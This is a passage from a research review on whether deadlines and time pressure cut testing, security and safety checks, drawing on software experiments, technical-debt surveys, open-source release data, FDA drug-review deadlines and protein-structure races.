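| 70% | 0% | – | – | 37% | 27% |
| 75% | 0% | 44% | 33% | – | – |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 19% | 40% | 36% |

Shortcuts did not disappear in either experiment when 50% of deadlines were impossible. In the first, they almost vanished when 90% were impossible, but only after the students had changed partners halfway through. In the second, students still took shortcuts on 40% of impossible deadlines at that level. Basten and colleagues could not say where the real threshold lies. They had also held a trial session with penalties that put the threshold at two thirds, but participants did not settle on reporting delays even when 90% of deadlines were impossible.

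In Basten and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of all tasks with a shortcut rose from 26% to 36% when impossible deadlines were common. A student with an impossible deadline was less likely to take a shortcut in that condition, but there were far more such deadlines. Basten and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that high pressure improves quality, but a customer would care about the share of all tasks with a shortcut.

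The statistical support from the programming experiment is also weak. A test that pooled all 904 decisions found a significant difference between the levels of pressure, but decisions by the same pair of students are not independent. A test across pairs of students found no significant trend.

Time pressure does not always make people hide problems. In another experiment in the review by Kuutila and colleagues, people short of time were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for doing so. In another, high time pressure made people less inclined to continue a troubled project.

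### Tests that only confirm the specification

Testers can also miss dangerous failures through confirmation bias, which here means mostly writing tests that confirm what the specification says. If a specification says that a telephone number field accepts digits, for example, they may test it with digits but not with the plus sign used in international numbers. They are then likely to miss failures in situations that the specification's writers did not consider.

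*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines four experiments on whether time pressure worsens confirmation bias. In the original experiment, at the University of Oulu in Finland, 42 graduate students designed tests for a music player that also recommends concerts. Half had 30 minutes and the rest had an hour. The students' instructors had encouraged them in class to test beyond the specification.

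Both groups mostly wrote tests that confirmed the specification, and they did not differ significantly in this bias. The hurried group wrote 174 valid tests and the group with an hour wrote 197. Of the 23 additional tests, 21 confirmed the specification and only two went beyond it. The researchers had identified 50 possible tests that went beyond the specification, so there was plenty left to test, yet six of the 21 students with an hour finished early.

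When Salman and colleagues pooled the original experiment with three replications, they found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias, unlike in the original alone. The pooled result deserves more weight, because an experiment with 42 people can easily miss a modest effect. However, results varied between the sites, and the researchers could not identify a feature of the sites that explained why.

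Under time pressure, a smaller share of the tests covered unexpected situations, where many dangerous failures occur. This is the closest these experiments come to supporting the claim that deadlines cut safety work proportionally more than other work. But not every unusual test concerns safety. Failing to handle a plus sign in a telephone number, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone. Time pressure can have a similar effect in other fields. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists working with AI, cites research in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed.

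A hurried team might now ask an AI model to write its tests, which would save time but might not remove confirmation bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, presented in October 2025, reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, also favored tests that confirmed the specification. The paper reports no deadline, so the result is evidence of the model's own tendency, not of an effect of time pressure. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better. The paper's proposed remedy is to have several AI agents work together on the tests.

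### Security that nobody asked for

Developers may leave security out even when they have enough time for it. A website's developers should add random data, called a salt, to each user's password and store the result as a hash, a code that is very hard to reverse. If the site stored passwords as readable text, a thief who copied the database could use them immediately.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to program the registration page of a social network. They told ten of the students to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the others. Of the ten who were told, seven made some attempt and four met the researchers' standard. None of the others stored the passwords securely.

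Lack of time does not explain this well. The session lasted up to eight hours, including a survey and an interview. Four students who had been told nothing about security finished working code in under three and a half hours, so they probably had time to protect the passwords. Two students who had received the security instruction wrote working, secure code in about the same time, using a function built into their programming framework.

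An earlier trial of the same task suggests that haste can still make things worse. Naiakshina and colleagues had told seven students to expect four or five hours of work, with a maximum of eight. Some who had not finished by then became frustrated and gave up, leaving code that was insecure or did not work, and in interviews they said timing was a major factor. But some students who had not been thinking about security went back and added it after a survey question mentioned password storage. The researchers then advertised eight hours, clarified the task and raised the payment from €60 to €100, so we can't attribute the smoother sessions that followed to the longer schedule alone.

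Students might not bother to protect imaginary users. Across this experiment and a second one, 28 of 40 students did not implement secure storage, and 15 of them said they would have done so for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. The freelancers' solutions were about as good as the students'. Asking for security made a significant difference, but offering €200 instead of €100 did not. Some freelancers said they would have stored passwords securely without being asked, although they had not done so in their first submissions.

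Many of the freelancers also used outdated methods or confused encoding a password with protecting it. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) similarly describes developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice. Better tools or training would help such developers more than another week of work.

Deadlines could still matter indirectly. A manager in a hurry might write a shorter specification that omits the security requirements, and developers would then deliver an insecure product even with plenty of time. Researchers could separate the two causes by varying both the deadline and the instruction to include security. If a longer deadline helped only developers who had been given that instruction, that would suggest that time matters once somebody has asked for the work.

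### How far the results apply to real projects

None of these experiments measured how a team divides a shrinking schedule between features and safety work. The students in the Aalto experiment had two equally important tasks, but both involved checking a system, not adding functions to it. The Oulu students only designed tests. The password studies combined features with security, and many students treated security as an afterthought. However, the main studies did not compare short deadlines with long ones. None of the experiments compared first versions with updates either. A direct test would give teams a list of features to build and a hazard analysis to complete, then shorten the deadline and measure how much of each they finished.

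The tasks were also clearer than much of the work before a real launch. The Aalto students, for example, had a finished specification and instructions for reviewing it. If haste harms complex or poorly defined work more, these results may understate the damage in real projects. The database experiment does not establish whether it does, because its tasks were also well structured and the loss of accuracy was statistically significant only for the simple ones.

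The students' mistakes could not injure anyone, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. People may be more careful when lives are at stake, but they may also have stronger reasons to hide a delay when their jobs depend on the launch. Basten and colleagues add that real developers have options their students lacked, such as working at night to meet an impossible deadline or taking shortcuts even when a deadline is feasible.

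The experiments were short, too, whereas months of pressure can exhaust people. Over a longer period, managers can also change how much testing a project does, which students in a laboratory could not. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, when the developers of the Firefox web browser moved to more frequent releases, they repeated fewer of their old tests on each new version and hired contractors to help test.

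## Surveys and project records on deadlines and technical debt

Researchers who study deadlines in companies either ask developers what went wrong or examine what they produced. Most of this research concerns technical debt, which includes missing tests but also clumsy code and outdated documents that may not affect safety.

### What developers blame

InsighTD is a questionnaire about technical debt that research teams have given to software professionals. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) combines 653 valid responses from Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Serbia and the United States. Respondents picked a project they had worked on, described an example of debt that had significantly affected it, and explained in their own words what had caused the debt. The researchers sorted these explanations by cause, and deadlines were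 the most common.

Berenguer, Borges and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Relationship between Technical Debt Management and Software Development Issues*, report how often the same 653 people named each cause. Deadlines came first with 169 mentions, followed by ineffective project management with 98, inappropriate planning with 83 and lack of technical knowledge with 80. But respondents made 1,695 mentions of 96 causes, so deadlines account for only a tenth of the total, and at most about a quarter of respondents named them.

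The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted lack of technical knowledge, lack of experience and lack of qualified staff as separate causes, but together these have 192 mentions, more than deadlines alone. Grouping deadlines with pressure and inaccurate time estimates gives 278 mentions, which makes time the leading cause again.

The questionnaire also asked whether anyone could have prevented the debt, and how. This is close to asking what would have happened if the deadline had moved. Deadlines are much less prominent in these answers, with only 26 of 819 suggestions (about 3%) calling for better-planned deadlines. Respondents more often suggested well-defined requirements (57), good working practices (49), better project management (43) and training (36). Some may have left deadlines out because they had no power to change them. Among those who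 thought prevention impossible, a short deadline was the most common reason, with 14 of 63 mentions.

Missing or inadequate tests made up a fifth of the examples, second only to poor design. Ramač and colleagues found that planning and management causes, which include deadlines, were especially likely to lead to this kind of debt, while technical problems in development were more likely to lead to poor code or design. This fits the idea that testing suffers when a project runs late, but deadlines make up only about a quarter of the planning and management group, which also includes poor leadership and staff working for several clients. The survey also does not separate tests for dangerous failures from other tests.

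The most common effect of debt was late delivery. Ramač and colleagues speculate that this creates a vicious circle, much like the capability trap, in which the debt from one deadline makes the next one harder to meet.

### Why surveys may overstate the effect

Before describing an example of technical debt, respondents read a definition of it as outstanding work that benefits a project in the short term but may do it greater harm later. After reading this, a respondent is likely to recall a case in which a team saved time rather than one in which the team didn't know a better approach.

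The format of the question also affects the answers. In 2015 Neil Ernst and others asked 536 people at three large organizations to rank a prepared list of 14 causes by how much debt each could produce. Respondents ranked poor early choices about a system's architecture first. People who answer in their own words may instead name whatever comes to mind most easily, such as the deadline on a late project.

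Half of the InsighTD respondents were developers, who often have to meet dates that someone else has set, so it is easy for them to blame a tight schedule. *How Experience Impacts Practitioners’ Perception of Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Freire, Rios and colleagues, 2021) compared the most and least experienced respondents, 227 people in all. Deadlines and inappropriate planning led both groups' lists of likely causes, so beginners are not the only ones who blame deadlines. Lack of qualified staff made the top ten only among the experts, and failure to adopt good practices made it only among the beginners, which suggests that at least some of the answers depend on the respondent's experience.

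The survey's research teams also asked respondents to describe debt that had done significant damage, so nobody described a project that met a tight deadline without harm. The teams recruited people through personal contacts, industry groups and social media, so the sample is not representative of the profession.

### Where tight deadlines come from

In *What's behind tight deadlines?*, Rebouças de Almeida, Treude and Kulesza (2023) asked 71 practitioners for examples of how business decisions contribute to technical debt. Tight deadlines again came first, with 19 mentions, just ahead of market pressure and putting features before quality, with 17 each. The question encouraged respondents to blame the business side, and only 9% of them had purely business jobs, but their examples show how the deadlines arose.

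Some deadlines came from bad planning. One respondent described marketing promotions that fell on the same dates every year, yet for more than ten years managers had treated the software for them as a new emergency and shown no interest in tests. Others described salespeople who promised delivery dates without asking the engineers, and managers who waited until a law had taken effect to request the changes it required. Moving the date might rescue one of these projects, but the same managers would soon set another impossible date.

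Another respondent described a team that could spend a week either building a feature that would earn 50 million over a year or improving its regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The respondent said finance would press the team to build the feature. This example involves no deadline. If the team had a second week, it might well spend it on another feature because the benefit is easy to measure, which is the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave.

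### Debt before releases in eight projects

Edbert and colleagues looked for the effect of deadlines in the code of eight open-source projects that release new versions on a regular schedule. For each day with changes, they took the last version of the code and used SonarQube to estimate its repair time. SonarQube is a program that detects "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as overly complex functions.

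They then plotted how fast the repair time grew between each release and the next, a period they call a window, and sorted the curves by shape. In a "valley", the growth of debt slows after one release and speeds up before the next. In a "hill", growth peaks somewhere within the window. The table gives each project's most common shape, along with its age and number of contributors as listed in the study.

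| Project | Most common shape | Share of windows | Did debt build up towards release? | Age in months | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | Valley | 56.3% | Yes | 137 | 4,021 |
| GitLab | Valley | 50.0% | Yes | 161 | 6,976 |
| Ansible | Valley | 50.0% | Yes | 156 | 5,566 |
| Kubernetes | Hill | 74.1% | Yes | 129 | 3,757 |
| Django | Hill | 42.6% | No clear pattern | 237 | 2,614 |
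| Jenkins | Constant | 43.0% | No clear pattern | 221 | 795 |
| Eclipse | Irregular | 48.0% | No clear pattern | 288 | 180 |
| Go | Double hill | 27.8% | No clear pattern | 639 | 2,168 |

The division into two groups of four makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Kubernetes and Django both mostly produced hills, but Edbert and colleagues put them in opposite groups because the peaks came shortly before the release in Kubernetes and near the middle in Django. If we count only valleys and steady increases, debt was growing faster towards the release in 69% of windows for Home Assistant, 59% for GitLab, 50% for Ansible, 40% for Django and 7% for Kubernetes. Ansible's percentages imply that it had only about six windows. Edbert and colleagues sorted the curves by eye and ran no statistical tests, and they say they found no evidence that deadlines caused the debt.

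Debt can also grow faster before a release because developers write more code. If every 100 lines add ten minutes of repairs, going from 1,000 to 3,000 lines a day raises the debt added daily from 100 minutes to 300, though the code is no worse. Edbert and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the code. They found that the number of changes jumped in the week before 53% of Home Assistant's deadlines and 63% of GitLab's. But the amount of code changed jumped before only 16% and 29% of them, so extra code probably doesn't explain all of the faster growth in debt. Ansible's debt grew faster before half of its releases without any such jump in activity.

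Projects also record bugs and planned tasks as "issues" in a public list. In Kubernetes, new bug issues jumped before 63% of deadlines, while new issues about cleaning up code jumped before only 26% of deadlines and after 59%. Developers may have postponed cleanup until after the release. In Home Assistant, bug issues jumped after 69% of deadlines. This could reflect rushed work, but many people also start using the new version then and notice its faults.

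### Does maturity protect a project?

Edbert and colleagues suggest that deadlines have little effect on mature projects, because the four projects without a clear pattern were all more than 200 months old. If they are right, that would indirectly support the claim that first versions suffer most.

However, the study gives the wrong age for Go. It lists the language as 639 months old, or 53 years, but Google released it in 2009, so it was about 185 months old when the study came out in 2025. That is below 200 months but still older than any of the four projects in which debt built up, so age still separates the two groups. With this correction, Go is only about two years older than GitLab.

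The number of contributors separates the groups just as well. All four projects in which debt built up had more than 3,700 contributors, and the other four had fewer than 2,700. Edbert and colleagues also note this, and suggest that large groups find it harder to coordinate their work. Eight projects are too few to show which explanation is right, or whether either is. A characteristic unrelated to debt would have a 1 in 35 chance of dividing the projects perfectly into these two groups, and the more characteristics researchers examine, the more likely they are to find one that does. The release schedule does not explain the difference, because Home Assistant, GitLab and Django all release monthly.

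We can learn little about first versions from any of this, because the youngest project was more than ten years old. Judging by its percentages, Home Assistant's data cover 32 monthly windows, less than three years of its history.

### Schedules that managers shortened

Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, had teams' estimates of the time they needed for projects at a technology company between 1984 and 1994. They measured pressure as the share of that time that managers removed. Open-source projects rarely record such estimates.

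Projects took less time and work under moderate pressure than under very low or very high pressure, which gives a U-shaped curve. Development was fastest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, and took the least work when they cut it by 74%. On those figures, a team that asked for 12 months should get about five to finish soonest, or about three to use the least labor. Most projects seem unlikely to withstand such cuts. The teams may have asked for far more time than they needed, or the sample, which Nan and colleagues admit was small, may have been too small to locate the bottom of the curve.

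They found no significant effect of pressure on quality, but they measured quality as lines of code per defect that testers found before delivery, so a team that tests less can get a better score. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines contains 100 defects. Thorough testers who find 80 of them give it a score of 1,250, while hurried testers who find 40 give it 2,500. If deadlines led these teams to skip tests, the data might show no change in quality, or even an improvement.

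Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, studied a much larger company and found the same curve for budgets but not for schedules. Moderate budget pressure went with faster and cheaper development, while very high or very low pressure went with slower and more expensive development. Nan and Harter suggest that client involvement may have reduced the benefits of a tight schedule. Their analysis held quality constant to isolate the effects on time and effort, so it does not show whether tight schedules made the software worse. The budget result is a reminder that projects can run short of money as well as time, and three more months before a launch will not produce a security review if there is no money to pay the reviewers.

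### Speed, stability and AI coding tools

Teams that release software quickly are not necessarily under more pressure. DORA, a research program that became part of Google Cloud in 2018, has spent more than a decade studying how fast and how reliably organizations release software. It measures speed partly by how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. According to the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the program grew out of research that found in 2013 that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases.

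Frequent releases may help because they make each date less important. A team that releases daily can hold an untested change until tomorrow, but a team that releases yearly must ship it now or make customers wait another year. Good automated tests could also explain why speed and stability go together, since they let a team check each change quickly. In either case, a manager who demanded more releases from a team without such tests could not expect the same result.

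AI coding tools seem to have weakened the link between speed and stability. DORA's 2024 report associated greater use of AI with slower and less stable delivery. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. DORA's 2026 report on the financial returns from AI uses a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts the tools, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). If the company also released 30% more changes, the number of failures would rise by 56%.

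These findings are evidence against the idea that developers neglect checks only because they lack time. A tool that writes code faster ought to free some hours for testing, yet the respondents who used AI more reported less stable software. Managers may have expected more features because of the tools, which would leave developers as hurried as before. The AI-written code may also have contained more faults, or reviewers may have had more of it than they could read. DORA's survey data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and coding tools have improved since the survey was taken in the summer of 2025.

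### Why the surveys and the records disagree

The surveys and the records could both be accurate about deadlines. Suppose 100 teams face a tight deadline and ten of them build up serious debt because of it. If a survey asks about damaging debt, those ten teams will truthfully blame the deadline. A researcher who examines the code of all 100 will find that 90 met the date without much harm. InsighTD collected cases like the ten, while Edbert and colleagues looked at every release in the periods they studied, whether or not anything went wrong.

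Some deadlines are also firmer than others. Open-source projects with regular releases can usually postpone unfinished work, but a company that has promised a customer a complete system by a certain day, or a team preparing software for an annual promotion, may not be able to. Open-source project records may therefore understate the effects of immovable deadlines.

The disagreement is hardest to resolve for safety work because the records hardly measure it. A fifth of the InsighTD examples involved inadequate testing, but SonarQube's estimate of repair time covers only code smells. None of these studies counted the hours that teams took from safety work and from features, so they cannot show which lost the larger share.

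InsighTD may already contain some evidence about first versions. About 17% of the systems respondents described were less than a year old, and researchers could check whether respondents blamed deadlines more often for the debt in those systems than in older ones. Ramač and colleagues used system age only to test whether it affected how familiar respondents were with technical debt, and found that it did not.

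## Natural experiments in drug review and structural biology

When a software project is both late and full of faults, bad planning may explain both. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a deadline that outsiders imposed on many similar tasks at once. In 1992, the US Congress imposed such a deadline on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

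Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA could take as long as it liked over an application. The act let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs, those that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months for standard drugs. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the limit for standard drugs fell to ten months. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

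### Approvals just before the deadline

Some earlier studies examined whether the overall rate of drug safety problems changed after Congress introduced review deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, instead compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that approvals piled up shortly before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the review period month by month for 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the law, approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month until 1997 and in the tenth month after that. Before the law, approvals did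 not bunch in any of these months. It is hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would have shifted when the deadline moved, so the deadline almost certainly changed when reviewers finished.

Whether it also made their decisions worse is harder to establish. The 2008 study counted drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. There were 14 among the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and seven among the 216 approved at other times. The odds of a problem were therefore 14 to 83 in the first group and 7 to 209 in the second, which gives

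odds ratio = (14/83) / (7/209) ≈ 5.

This is a crude ratio, because it makes no allowance for other differences between the two groups.

The most obvious difference is difficulty. If reviewers finish simple cases early and need all the available time for risky ones, drugs approved near the deadline will cause more problems even if nobody hurried. But then drugs approved after the deadline should cause the most problems, and the comparison group contained many of those. After 1997, reviewers seem to have approved no standard drugs in the eighth or ninth month and few before that, so most standard drugs in the comparison group must have missed the deadline. Some had probably gone back to the company for more work, since the FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting an application. If these slower cases turned out safer, the extra months may have helped, whether the FDA spent them on review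 or the company spent them gathering evidence.

### A dispute over a few drugs

FDA officials replied that the study contained errors. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections in a letter that July but said the agency's records were wrong too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch". He published his data and a 151-page memo.

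In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is 13 drugs in the first group and 11 or 12 in the second, which gives a crude odds ratio between 3.1 and 3.4, down from about 5. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 8. If three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The result therefore depends heavily on accurate records, which is why the argument about errors mattered.

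The 2012 study covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its novelty, the company's experience and the year of application. For drugs approved near a deadline, Carpenter and colleagues estimated odds ratios of 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32. The FDA and drug companies also issued more safety alerts about these drugs. Companies discontinued more dosage forms of these drugs too, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

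The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then disputed these results as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the 2012 study omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the relationship between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Two of them, Lanthier and Nardinelli, had also helped write the FDA's 2008 response, and all three contributed to a further study that used the agency's internal database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs submitted after the deadline for standard drugs had fallen to ten months. By July 2016, 11 of them had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The timing of the approval did not predict either outcome. RAPS, a society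 for regulatory professionals, described this measure as how close the FDA's approval was to the review goal date.

This later study has a clear advantage because serious side effects can take years to appear, and every drug in it had been on sale for at least six years. Side effects of a drug approved in 2007 had far less time to appear before Carpenter and colleagues finished their analysis. But the 2017 study left out drugs submitted between 1993 and most of 1997, when standard drugs had a 12-month limit. With only 11 withdrawals, it could also easily have missed a real effect.

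Schick, Miller and colleagues found that drugs with priority review were 3.51 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning. The six-month limit on reviewing these drugs could explain the difference, which would support Carpenter, but so could the fact that priority drugs are more innovative, so doctors know less about their risks. Priority status doesn't explain the 2012 results, because Carpenter and colleagues had adjusted for it.

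Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the FDA economists were defending their own agency and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is much stronger than the evidence that they made drugs less safe. An effect on safety is plausible but probably smaller than the original odds ratio of 5, and the counts are too low to rule out no effect.

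None of these studies shows whether the law did more harm than good. The law brought useful drugs to patients sooner and provided money for staff. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A comparison of drug safety before and after 1992 would therefore combine the effects of the deadline and the extra reviewers.

### What reviewers may have skipped

Reviewers usually settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, near the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that they were rushing to finalize labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. The agency's advisory committees help with both problems. In 2008, members discussed the label in some depth at 24 of 26 committee meetings on new drugs.

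Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were significantly less likely to go before a committee once deadlines applied. Among drugs with a deadline, those approved in the last two months before it also seemed less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If the pattern is real, it resembles the squeeze on late testing that Brooks described. It would also mean that reviewers could make a drug more dangerous even when they were right to approve it, for instance by leaving a harmful interaction with another drug off the label.

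### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at approval dates in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

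Official targets can't explain this, because they are measured from the application date, not January 1. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a quota would produce a rush then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

They then found about 20% more reports of side effects for drugs approved in December than for drugs approved for the same disease in other months of the same year. This difference was statistically significant in Europe but, with the same adjustment, fell just short of the usual threshold in the United States. The December drugs had even more reports when regulators had left an unusually large share of the year's approvals until December.

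Popular drugs draw more side-effect reports than equally safe unpopular ones, but adjusting for US sales did not change the result. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. To check whether companies had timed risky applications to fall due during the Christmas rush, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each US application should have been decided. Drugs due in December had no more side effects than others. That makes strategic timing by companies unlikely, but regulators still chose which drugs to finish in December, and those choices may have differed from their choices during the rest of the year in ways the data do not capture.

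Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the number of additional deaths linked to December approvals. The United States and Europe together approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug from another month had about 1,200 reports of side effects. A 20% increase is 240 more reports per drug, or about 18,500 in total. In the United States, 7.6% of reports involved a death, which would mean about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. These numbers are very uncertain, because a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

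If the effect is real, removing the official deadlines would not stop regulators from hurrying, since some of them appear to hurry to clear their pending work.

### Racing to publish a protein

Scientists racing to make a discovery have no deadline, but they can lose much of the credit if someone else publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this affects structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drug and vaccine designers use these shapes. To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and adjusts a computer model until it fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient adjustment both make the result more accurate.

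Hill and Stein's model has two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Neither can see how far the other has got. A scientist who spends time m on the project can expect a reward of

P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [πW + (1 − π)L].

P is the project's potential, the acclaim a perfect result would bring, and Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves after working for time m. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. W and L are the shares of credit for finishing first and second, and π is the probability of finishing first, which falls as m rises.

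Suppose a project reaches a quality of 0.8 after nine months of work and 0.9 after 12. The reward is P times the quality for the winner of a race and 40% of that for the loser, and a few months' delay doesn't matter in itself. A scientist with no rival will take 12 months. If there is certainly a rival, and finishing in nine months raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the expected reward is 0.66P for nine months and 0.63P for 12, so the scientist will take nine. If there is only an even chance that a rival exists, the expected rewards are 0.73P and 0.77P, so the scientist will take 12.

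P multiplies the reward for both schedules, so a protein's importance alone gives a scientist no reason to hurry. But a more important protein attracts more rivals, because scientists will invest more to start a project with a bigger prize. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important proteins. It also predicts more haste when the gap between first and second prize is larger, or when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

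### Quality in the Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit their results, makes the prediction unusually easy to test. It records when scientists collected their X-ray data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also scores each structure on measures that the scientists cannot manipulate, such as how much detail the X-rays revealed and how well the model fits data set aside for checking. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into a quality index.

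They analyzed 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th), excluding structures from publicly funded groups that had less reason to race. About 6% of low-potential projects ended in a race, meaning that two teams had finished the same protein before either result became public. The rate was nearly four percentage points higher for high-potential projects.

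The table shows the differences in time and quality, calculated from their published estimates. Quality is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much structures typically vary.

| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 2.4 months shorter | 0.67 lower |
| Adjusted for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.61 lower |
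| Projects with the same lead scientist | 1.5 months shorter (not significant) | 0.49 lower |
| Same lead scientist, adjusted for size | 1.3 months shorter (not significant) | 0.45 lower |

Adjusting for protein size barely changes the results, even though important proteins might be larger and harder to solve. The gap in quality shrinks by about a quarter among projects with the same lead scientist, so part of it may arise because careless scientists prefer fashionable proteins. Most of the gap remains, though, so the same people seem to do worse work on more important proteins.

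The time figures are less reliable than the quality figures because they leave out the months scientists spend growing crystals, often the longest part of the work. A scientist in a race might settle for poor crystals and then need longer to build the model, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than two months.

A protein's potential alone does not reliably predict the quality of its structure. Potential and the year of deposit together account for about 7% of the variation in quality. Adding the protein's size raises this to 21%, while adding the lead scientist's identity instead raises it to 48%. Predicted citations only roughly measure how much competition a scientist feels, so a better measure might explain more of the variation. Competition can still lower average quality substantially, even if it does not reliably predict the quality of a single project.

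### Was the race to blame?

Proteins can be difficult for reasons other than size, so Hill and Stein also studied a group of scientists with less reason to hurry. Structural genomics groups receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'.

If quality falls with potential only because important proteins are harder, it should fall just as steeply in these groups. It fell less steeply, which suggests that the race caused at least part of the decline elsewhere. In a hypothetical case where quality dropped by 0.7 standard deviations among scientists who race and by 0.2 among those who don't, difficulty would explain 0.2 of the drop and the race 0.5. This assumes that difficulty lowers quality equally in both groups, which may not be true if their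 equipment or methods differ.

Hill and Stein tested the explanation again with a survey experiment on researchers from several fields. They randomly varied how important a project seemed, and researchers expected more competition for the important ones. They also randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face, and researchers who believed they had strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality control checks. Random assignment rules out the explanation that competitive projects are just harder. People may behave differently in their own laboratories than in a survey, but these results agree with those from the archive.

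This evidence comes closer than the drug studies to showing that pressure reduces checking. It also lends some support to the claim that first versions suffer most, because every structure in the main analysis was the first of its protein. First structures of important proteins suffered less when structural genomics groups solved them, so racing to be first made the problem worse than being first alone would have.

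### The cost of doing it again

Scientists later recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better structures of the same proteins. The main reward had already been claimed by then, so they presumably had less reason to rush. But improving a structure nearly always requires a completely new experiment, which typically costs $120,000, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these improvements since the archive opened in 1971, enough for 19,000 to 55,000 experiments at that price.

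Fixing rushed work in structural biology costs about as much as the original work, unlike patching software. Another laboratory may have to pay for it, while the scientists who rushed keep the credit for being first, so they have little reason to consider the expense.

### Reviewers, scientists and engineers

FDA reviewers check other people's work, much like the independent security testers at HealthCare.gov, and nearly everything they do is safety work. Their experience can show whether a deadline makes checking less thorough, but not whether an engineering team would cut checks before features. Unlike most product teams, they could also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers leaned towards approval because the public and the industry judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. Rejecting a drug brings immediate complaints, and the harm it might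 have done remains unknown.

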